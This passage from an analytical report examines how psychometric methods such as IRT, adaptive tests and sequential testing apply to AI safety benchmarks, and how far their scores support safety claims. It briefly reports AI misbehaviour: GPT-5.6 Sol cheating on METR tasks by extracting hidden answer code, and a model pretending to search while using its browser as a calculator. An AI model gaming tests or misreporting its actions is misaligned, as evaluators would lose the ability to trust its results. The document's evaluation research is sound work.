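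Adaptive selection weakens person-fit statistics further. It favors items with a pass probability near 0.5, which have almost no weight in l_z. If discriminations are equal and every item has the same pass probability, l_z depends only on the number of passes, which the evaluator has already used to estimate ability. No contrast between easy and hard items is left to examine. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier work that found l_z most effective on long tests with items of varied difficulty, whereas a good adaptive test tends to be short, with items of similar difficulty.

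Short tests also make response fingerprints less reliable for identifying a model. The 41 pairs of models with indistinguishable abilities still disagree on about 21% of items, which would mean about 105 disagreements over 500 items. Over ten items, a substituted model would match all of the stored marks 9% of the time. The original model, which disagrees with itself on 2.8% of items, would differ from the stored marks on at least one item 25% of the time. An adaptive test may also select items that the evaluator has no stored responses for.

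A fixed subset at least gives every model the same items, so the collection of fingerprints grows each time the subset is used. Evaluators who prefer adaptive tests could add the random control sample recommended earlier for new models. Its items vary in difficulty as much as the benchmark's do, which suits person-fit. But nobody has tested person-fit for this purpose on fewer than 100 items, so an evaluator who is seriously worried about a model's behavior under test should use more than the 50 control items.

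## Can a benchmark score support the claim that a model is safe?

Even if a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, someone has to decide whether its score is good enough. Psychometricians distinguish two purposes of testing. A *norm-referenced* test compares test-takers with each other, as an entrance exam does when a university has only 100 places. A *criterion-referenced* test compares each test-taker with a fixed standard, as a driving test does, so everyone could pass or everyone could fail. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a criterion-referenced test, because the safest of ten models may still be too dangerous.

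### Testing against a standard

Researchers have designed short safety tests mainly to rank models or estimate their scores, so they choose items that are informative about the models they have. A test for judging models against a standard would instead use items that are informative at the standard. If the standard is an ability of 2, for example, an item with discrimination and difficulty both equal to 2 provides 1.0 units of information about a model exactly at the standard, but only 0.07 about a model with an ability of 0. Having so little information about the weaker model hardly matters, because the evaluator doesn't need to know how far below the standard it is.

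Sequential pass/fail testing is the psychometric method closest to a release decision. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for inspecting batches of goods. The evaluator keeps testing until the evidence clearly favors a pass or a fail. In the following example, a failure rate of 1% is acceptable, 5% is unacceptable, and the evaluator tolerates a 5% risk of error in either direction.

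1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Draw a random item and let the judge mark the model's response.
3. Add 1.61 to the total for an unsafe response, or subtract 0.041 for a safe one.
4. Fail the model if the total reaches 2.94, pass it if the total reaches −2.94, and otherwise return to step 2.

The amounts in step 3 are ln(0.05/0.01) and ln(0.95/0.99), which compare how probable each response is at the two failure rates. The limit of 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). A model with no unsafe responses passes after 72 items, and a model with exactly one passes after 112. A model that gives two unsafe responses within the first eight items fails at the second one.

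A stricter standard makes the test much longer. If a failure rate of 0.01% is acceptable and 0.1% is not, even a model with no unsafe responses needs 3,270 items to pass. In the IRT version of the method, instead of two failure rates, the program compares two abilities on either side of the standard and selects the items that are most informative there.

Someone still has to decide what score counts as safe. For a licensing exam, a panel of experts often sets the pass mark by estimating how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. HarmBench has no pass mark, and a single one for all 400 items would make little sense because a failure rate of 1% might be tolerable for insults but not for chemical weapons.

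### What selection discards

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model gets the same mark, because such items can't affect a ranking. The 2PL also can't handle these items well. If no model passes an item, the item's best-fitting difficulty grows without limit.

For a safety decision, an item that every model fails may be the most important one in the benchmark. Suppose all 192 models explain how to make a particular poison. The item can't help a buyer choose between them, but it shows that they all share a dangerous flaw.

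Removing items that every model fails makes the models look safer. Suppose a model passes 360 of 400 items, and 20 of its 40 failures are on such items. Without those 20 items, its failure rate drops from 10% to 5.3%, but its rank stays the same.

Items that every model passes matter because a later model may fail them. If a developer's new training method accidentally weakens refusals that all earlier models had, a test without those items won't reveal the change. Items that nearly every model passes stay in the bank, but a program that selects items for a test rarely uses them.

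Fonseca Rivera and colleagues initially filtered out at most 188 items on which every model received the same mark, but their three short tests leave out 4,992 of the remaining 5,067. An evaluator who ranks models with a short test can still run the most dangerous requests separately and report every failure.

### What can a test without failures prove?

If a model fails a share p of all possible items, the chance that it passes n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

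p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 items, this is close to 3/n. The table applies the formula to three test lengths from earlier sections: a ten-item adaptive test, the 75 items in the three fixed tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and the 5,694 items of AIR-Bench.

| Random items, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures per million similar requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
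| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 75 | 3.9% | 39,200 |
| 5,694 | 0.053% | 526 |

A model that fulfils a quarter of harmful requests can still give ten perfect responses on a ten-item test. On a 75-item test, one failure raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 3.9% to 6.2%.

Even much larger samples can miss rare failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is about 0.003%. A sample of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

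These calculations assume that the evaluator notices every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed, more cautiously, that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the lowest rate they could rule out from 0.0004% to about 0.003%.

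### Why the bounds fail for adaptive tests

The formula works because every item has the same chance of being in the sample. In an adaptive test, the program picks items that separated earlier models, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold. The selected items are usually harder than average, but this makes a perfect result stronger evidence of safety only if the items that were hard for earlier models are also hard for the new model.

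Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 400 items concern biological weapons, and all earlier models refused them. An adaptive test leaves them out as uninformative. A new model complies with all 40 and refuses everything else, so its true failure rate is 10%. It still gets a perfect result on a 75-item adaptive test, and the formula would give a maximum failure rate of 3.9%. A random sample of 75 items would miss all 40 less than once in 5,000 draws.

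### From benchmark items to real requests

Random selection from a benchmark supports a conclusion about that benchmark. If a model passes all 5,694 AIR-Bench items, the evaluator knows its exact failure rate on those prompts, at least for one response to each. The 0.053% upper bound on the failure rate applies to a larger population of requests, and it holds only if the benchmark is a random sample of that population. AIR-Bench's prompts are built around 314 risk categories, so their mix of topics may not match what users ask.

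*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) proposes multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often real users make requests in that category. The paper illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-Bench and how often each topic appears in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The last column below applies this formula.

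| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 901 |

Yu and colleagues give figures of about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which don't match their formula and reverse the order of the two categories. Their main point still holds after correction, because refusal rates between 0.81 and 0.98 correspond to expected failures that differ by a factor of about 800. But the method assumes that a model fails real requests in a category as often as it fails the benchmark's prompts, and an evaluator would need to show that this is true.

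Some users are also persistent. If a model's output is partly random and the model refuses a request 99% of the time, someone who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response. A benchmark that collects one response per item would probably record a refusal.

### Three theories of validity

Evaluators who disagree about whether a benchmark is valid may be using different theories of validity. Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account strongly influenced educational testing, treated validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation and use of a score. On this view, validity is a matter of degree, and the consequences of using a test count as evidence. For example, if developers raised their HarmBench scores by making models refuse harmless medical questions, those refusals would be a reason not to use the score as a target.

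Michael Kane recast validation as an argument about a specific claim. The evaluator states the claim, lists each inference between the responses and the claim, and checks the evidence for each. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) adopt this position in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, where they write that validity belongs to an interpretation and use of a score, not to a test in the abstract. The same score can therefore support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

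Denny Borsboom's stricter and simpler theory holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the liquid expand, whatever anyone concludes from the reading. Borsboom therefore treats validity as a property of the test and the social consequences of using it as a separate matter.

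The claims that a HarmBench score can support depend on the theory of validity. Stewart and colleagues began with Borsboom's condition that a real attribute must cause the responses, and found that one trait could not account for them. On Borsboom's theory, the total score is therefore not a valid measure of a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. On Kane's theory, it can still support the claim that one model fulfilled fewer of these 400 requests than another. Stewart and colleagues also cite Kane for Borsboom's condition, but Kane would require it only for a claim about such an attribute.

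Kane's approach is the most useful for a release decision because it requires the developer to state exactly what the score is supposed to show. Messick's covers more but gives little guidance on when the evidence is sufficient. Borsboom's condition still matters because a common cause is a good reason to expect behavior to carry over to new requests. If a model refused 400 harmful requests because of a general tendency to refuse them, it should also refuse harmful requests in other conversations. The score gives no reason to expect this if the model has only learned to recognize those 400 prompts.

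### One claim, step by step

Suppose a developer reports that a model refused all 25 requests in a short version of HarmBench and concludes that it is safe to offer to the public. The table uses Kane's method to break this claim into separate inferences.

| Inference | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| From responses to marks | The judge marks this model's responses correctly | Partial |
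| From the short test to the full benchmark | A known error for models of this kind | Good for models like the earlier ones, weak for later ones |
| From the benchmark to similar harmful requests | The items represent those requests | Mostly missing |
| From test behavior to behavior in use | Pre-release results predict later failure rates | A few studies, mainly by one developer |
| From behavior in use to harm | Known consequences of the failures | Almost entirely missing |
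| From expected harm to release | An agreed limit on acceptable harm | Missing |

Psychometric item selection mainly concerns the inference from the short test to the full benchmark. Running all 400 items would make that inference unnecessary but would not change the other five.

A benchmark score can be poor evidence of safety because of how it is calculated. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they are unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7% of the records. R-Judge's main score, F1, gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, even though those five could all tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

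A good score on one benchmark is also not reliable evidence that a model is safe from other risks. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks for agents. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but was the worst at recognizing safe records on R-Judge. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because a small model lacks the skill to finish the tasks. The two scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across all 18.

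One way to validate a new benchmark is to compare it with one already shown to be valid. But Desai and colleagues point out that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so a high correlation between two of them could mean that both share a flaw.

### How often do designers provide the evidence?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, most of them about capabilities. Twenty-nine experts recorded how the benchmarks' designers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and supported their conclusions.

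| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used any random sampling of items | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions that designers gave, 47.8% were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept with no well-settled definition. The figure for validity evidence is based on a loose standard, because it includes designers who only argued that their tasks were realistic. The low figure for random sampling is a serious problem because the bounds on rare failures depend on random sampling.

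Yu and colleagues surveyed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% (79) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard. In 68% (143), each test consists of a single prompt and a single response. And 79% (166) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which don't distinguish a mild failure from a catastrophic one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

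Both surveys depend on human judgment. Experts who coded the same articles for Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.52), and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as trends, not precise measurements. Missing evidence doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, and a test that uses isolated prompts may be adequate for a claim about isolated prompts. Still, the surveys show that a developer usually can't cite the benchmark's own documentation to support a claim about deployment.

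Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported for recent commercial models, although it correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

### Do scores predict behavior in use?

*Predictive validity* is how well a test result predicts a later outcome. A school could check an entrance exam by comparing students' results with their grades a year later. The equivalent for safety would be comparing models' scores before release with the harm they cause afterwards, but no study seems to have done this.

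Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, come closest. They examined four successive GPT-5 models and recorded how often each gave disallowed responses in nine categories, such as hate or self-harm. Between one model and the next, this gives 27 increases or decreases to predict. They tested two methods of prediction:

- *Challenging Prompts* is a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses the results in its safety reports and launch decisions.
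- *Deployment simulation* uses a representative sample of recent conversations. The researchers remove the old model's last response and have the new model write its own.

| Method | Correct directions, all 27 changes | Correct directions, 13 changes of at least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 16 | 7 |
| Deployment simulation | 20 | 12 |

Challenging Prompts got 16 of the 27 right, little better than the 13.5 a coin toss would get on average. Three of its wrong predictions were ties on extremism, where every model scored 0.0% unsafe, and Williams and colleagues count these ties as wrong. Without them, it got 16 of 24 right, which a coin toss would match or beat about 8% of the time.

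The extremism result shows that a model can keep a perfect test score while its rate of extremist responses in actual use rises. That rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. The test showed no change at any point, so a developer relying on it would not have noticed the increase. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the first rate may rest on only one or two cases.

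A benchmark can underestimate or overestimate how often a model fails in use, and tests with difficult prompts overestimate it. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe responses to 3.9% of the Challenging Prompts on sexual content, about 44 times the rate of 0.089% in use. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk, but in this case the benchmark rate was not a lower bound on how often the model failed.

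Deployment simulation was clearly better at predicting the direction of change, but its advantage in predicting exact rates is less certain. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. It beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't treat the result as confirmed. Its worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a true rate of 35.2.

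The study covers one developer's closely related models, and the researchers invented the method that did best. The outcomes are grades from another OpenAI model, not injuries, crimes or complaints. If that grader misses a kind of failure before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, so the forecast will look accurate. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well HarmBench scores would predict harm across developers.

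Outsiders usually can't get private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They ranked five OpenAI models by how often each misbehaved in each of 18 categories. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with those from real use. This is encouraging for data that is two to three years old, but the predictions were much worse for failures involving tools and longer tasks, which are becoming more common.

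Other evidence compares scores on one test with scores on another. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Both scores measure compliance with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

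### What imperfect scores are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that no single test supports a release decision in any field. A doctor, for example, uses an imperfect blood test together with an examination and the patient's history. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and concludes that benchmark scores "remain useful evidence" if evaluators interpret them carefully. It recommends reporting capability, behavior under attack and the developer's safety practices separately rather than as one score.

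A hypothetical example shows how much a pass can support a safety claim. Suppose half of all candidate models meet a safety standard. A model that meets it passes a test 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model meets the standard rises from 50% to 83%. After a fail, it drops to 6%. Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise the 83% to 96%, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A second benchmark with the same judge and similar prompts would add much less. The calculation requires the error rates, which nobody knows for current safety benchmarks.

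A bad benchmark result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, the evaluator has found a danger, regardless of how representative the prompt was or how many other prompts the model refused. A bad result can therefore be a good reason to delay a release, even when a perfect score on the same benchmark would be a poor reason to approve it.

Difficult test prompts and samples of ordinary use also miss different problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes targeted tests as better for rare but severe risks, because its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Simulation is better for estimating how often common failures will happen. A developer who uses both methods can claim that the model resisted a stated set of dangerous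 requests and that its common failures should stay near a stated rate. Users can check the predicted rate against later results if the developer publishes both, but they can't check a bare claim that the model is safe this way.

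## At which stages of safety evaluation are short tests useful?

A developer tests a model many times during training and after release, but uses only some of those tests to decide whether the public gets access to it. Short tests are most useful when an evaluator must make many comparisons and a later test can correct a mistake. The table applies this rule to five stages.

| Stage | Decision | Cost of a wrong answer | Suitable test |
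|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing training methods | Which method to develop further | Wasted work, which later tests can reveal | Fixed subset, the same for every version |
| Screening checkpoints | Which checkpoints to keep or examine | A loss of safety that stays hidden until the next full run | Adaptive test, plus requests that every model should refuse |
| Testing before release | Whether to release, restrict or retrain | Harm to the public | Full benchmark and targeted tests |
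| Outside audit | Whether to believe the developer's results | False assurance for users and regulators | Fresh random subset |
| Monitoring a deployed endpoint | Whether to run a new full evaluation | Users exposed to a change, or an unnecessary full run | Fixed subset with a measured baseline, plus some random items |

### Training and release

Developers who compare two training methods can use a short test to find large improvements but not small ones. They can run one fixed subset of items on both versions and examine the items on which the results differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 73 random items per version. For a drop from 6% to 5%, they need about 8,100, more than AIR-Bench contains. An item-by-item comparison takes somewhat fewer because two versions of one model usually fail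 many of the same requests, but the smaller drop still requires too many items for a short test.

Short tests save the most responses when developers screen checkpoints. Spagliardi and colleagues needed 172 responses per model across five safety benchmarks to reach a rank agreement of 0.90 with adaptive tests. At those lengths, screening 20 checkpoints takes 3,440 responses, compared with at most 12,240 for random subsets and about 169,000 for the full benchmarks. But those lengths were enough to rank different models, and successive checkpoints are usually much more alike. A trend over several checkpoints is therefore more reliable than the difference between two neighbors.

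Adaptive tests rarely include items that all earlier models passed, so the developer should also test each checkpoint on a few dozen requests that every model should refuse.

Before release, a short test saves work only if it reveals a failure serious enough to require retraining. Otherwise the developer still has to run the full benchmark and the targeted tests. Running them is easier to justify before release than during training, because there are far fewer release candidates than checkpoints.

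### Audits and monitoring

An outside auditor may not have the time or access to repeat every test, but can check a reported score on a fresh random subset of items without revealing in advance which ones will count. Suppose a developer reports a score of 0.98, and the auditor runs 200 random items and disputes the report if the model fails nine or more. The auditor would dispute an accurate report 2% of the time, and would dispute the report about 94% of the time if the model's true score were 0.93. An adaptive test is less suitable because the developer could blame a bad result on the calibration.

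The terms of an audit can matter more than which test items it uses. The research nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR writes that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Monitoring a deployed model means repeating a test many times, so false alarms add up. A weekly test at the 5% significance level produces 2.6 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. At the 0.1% level, a false alarm occurs about once every 19 years, but a change has to be about 1.7 times as large to trigger an alarm.

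As an example of such tracking, Truong and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate the ability of four versions of GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The last column is the probability of a safe response to an item with difficulty 0.

| Version | Ability | Probability of a safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 0301 (March 2023) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0613 (June 2023) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 1106 (November 2023) | 0.02 | 0.50 |
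| 0125 | −0.63 | 0.35 |

Truong and colleagues date version 0125 of GPT-3.5 Turbo to January 2023 and conclude that safety improved until June and then declined. That date is almost certainly a year too early, since OpenAI first offered the model to developers in March 2023. If version 0125 dates from January 2024, safety fell in two successive updates, and 0125 was both the newest and the least safe of the four versions.

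A short test could have detected some of these changes. Under the Rasch model, an evaluator would need at least 29 perfectly matched items per version to get a 95% interval that excludes zero for the drop from 0.99 to 0.02. Meeting the same criterion would take about 70 items per version for the drop from 0.02 to −0.63, and about 760 for the rise from 0.79 to 0.99.

Truong and colleagues have also built adaptive testing into HELM, the evaluation software behind the HELM Safety leaderboard. They published item difficulties for 22 HELM datasets, so evaluators can start without doing their own calibration. They demonstrated the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which was not used in the calibration, with questions from Civil Comments, a dataset that tests whether models recognize toxic comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection estimated the model's ability with much less error than random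 selection. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model and one dataset. HELM's volunteers also don't add new evaluations, so the difficulties will become outdated unless someone else recalibrates them. The tool's existence also doesn't show that anyone has used it to decide whether to release a model.

### Why agent tasks are harder to shorten

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network. Many of them run the model as an agent, and a single task can take hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks. An average run of one task lasts 89 minutes and uses 9.8 million tokens, so one pass over the benchmark takes about 68 hours of agent time and 450 million tokens.

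The cost of testing agents makes short tests attractive. Ndzomga estimates a median cost of about $800 to test one agent on a set of public agent benchmarks. Keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved would save about $450. Averaged over seven benchmarks, tasks selected this way gave a rank agreement of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for random subsets of the same size. On one web-navigation benchmark, the worst random subset had a rank agreement of only 0.54. Careful selection seems to matter more on these benchmarks than on HarmBench.

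IRT may not be the right way to choose them. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* reports results for 17 models, so a 2PL would have to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination from 17 outcomes, fewer than the 19 that were too few to select SafetyBench items. A simpler IRT model can also do worse than random selection. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, fitted a one-parameter model to eight agents and used 32 tasks to predict another agent's full score. The average error was 8.1 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for tasks chosen at random from across the difficulty levels.

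A small number of tasks also limits precision. Even if all 46 tasks had a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the agent's ability, the standard error would be 0.28. The full benchmark is already a short test, so an adaptive program would have few tasks to choose from. It would also have to wait for each result before choosing the next task. Running twenty 89-minute tasks one after another would take about 30 hours, whereas an evaluator can run a fixed subset in parallel and finish when the slowest task does.

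Partial success is another difficulty, because the 2PL scores it as failure. An agent that completes nine of the ten stages of a simulated break-in gets the same 0 as one that completes none, though it may be nearly as dangerous as one that completes all ten. Giving credit for intermediate progress, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* does, requires a graded model with even more parameters.

Treating each stage as a separate item would not solve this. An agent that can't log in also fails the nine later stages, so one cause produces ten failures. The 2PL model would treat these as ten independent pieces of evidence, and its standard error could be too small by a factor of about three. An evaluator can avoid this by treating the whole task as one graded item, or by scoring only the stages the agent reached.

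Existing benchmarks have few questions about some dangers, so there is little to shorten. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

### IRT on coding agents

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted the Rasch model to agents. An agent's performance depends partly on its *scaffold*, the software that gives the language model its tools and instructions. They therefore split ability into one part for the language model (θ_m) and one for the scaffold (θ_s):

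P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − b)

The formula predicts how an untested combination of language model and scaffold will perform if the evaluator has seen each of them in other combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, these predictions had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for predicting each task from its average success rate.

Ge and colleagues used the predicted ability as the starting point of an adaptive test. Before the agent had attempted any task, the estimate was as accurate as one from about ten random tasks. After about 40 tasks, the adaptive and random methods were equally accurate. A full run of 500 tasks costs $350 to $500, so skipping about ten tasks saves about $10 per agent. Stopping after 40 tasks saves far more, and this is also possible with randomly selected tasks.

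The method can't predict the ability of a language model that is missing from the earlier data. This seriously limits its use in safety testing, where evaluators usually want to know about a new model.

*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways of selecting tasks without calibration, so none of them uses any agent's earlier results. It tests them on ten benchmarks with 45 to 607 tasks each. One of its two goals is to find an agent's failures early, which is closer to what a safety evaluator needs than an accurate average score.

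### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the shortage of models by taking task difficulty from people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *time horizon*, with a method inspired by human psychometric studies. METR times skilled people on each task, or has experts estimate the time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that an agent should complete half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, where t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon:

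P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

In IRT terms, ln t is the task's difficulty and ln h is the agent's ability. The slope β resembles discrimination but varies by agent rather than by task. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR can fit this curve to one agent without results from others.

The time people take to complete a task is, on average, a reasonable measure of its difficulty. Ge and colleagues cite a study that found a linear relation between IRT difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Human time works less well as a measure for individual tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on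 the rest.

The curve can also give a lower score to a model with strictly better results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but this fell to nine hours when METR changed the model's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Those failures had been making the curve shallower, so changing them steepened it and lowered the predicted success rate on long tasks.

A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day. METR says it typically takes one to two weeks, because tasks break and people have to review suspicious runs. Using fewer tasks would reduce some of this work, but evaluating the most capable models requires more long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

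### When the scoring rule outweighs the statistics

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
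|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by at most 35%. Better item selection or a better IRT model would have improved this evaluation little. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

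The best rule for counting cheating depends on the claim. If an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, counting cheating as failure is risky, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success may credit the model with solving problems it only bypassed. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The cheating is also a safety finding that time horizons don't measure.

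### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, treats whole benchmarks as items and places models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, in which a model with capability C has an expected score of σ(a(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The second benchmark is then two units harder. If model B has taken only the second and scored 50%, it is one unit more capable than A and should score about 88% on the first. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks this way. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

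*Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to individual agent tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI. The broad order of models therefore doesn't depend much on whether the items are tasks or benchmarks.

A general capability scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a poor substitute for dangerous-capability tests. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field, and a model trained specifically for hacking could be one of them. The ECI is more useful for identifying when a short test needs checking, because selected items tend to fail on new models with a much higher ECI than the models used for calibration.

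Anthropic uses a version of the index internally, according to the third-party profile *Epoch AI*. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Here a laboratory is using IRT to track capability, not to shorten a safety test.

### A working procedure

An evaluator who wants to use a short test can proceed as follows.

1. **State the claim.** Write down the decision, the kind of request and the result that would change the decision. "The model fulfils fewer than 5% of requests for help with cybercrime" is specific enough to test.
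2. **Check the traits.** If models that are strict about one kind of request are often lax about another, plan a separate score for each.
3. **Calibrate.** Use published responses if the prompts and judge are the same, and put priors on the item parameters. With only a few dozen models, a random subset is safer. Check the judge against human grades as well. Caban proposes a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment.
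4. **Validate on later models.** Build the test on models released before a certain date, try it on newer ones, and keep it only if it does better than random items.
5. **Keep a random control sample.** Run it on every new model to find out whether the selected items still work.
6. **Report intervals.** Give the scoring rule with them. If two reasonable rules lead to different decisions, report both results.
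7. **Escalate near a threshold.** Run the full benchmark if the interval includes the value that would change the decision.

Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 5%, and a model fails three of the 100 random items in a short test. The 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 0.6% to 8.5%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model meets the limit. If the full benchmark has 1,000 items and the model fails 30, the observed failure rate is still 3%, but the interval for similar requests is 2.0% to 4.3%. The full run therefore supports the claim that the model meets the limit.
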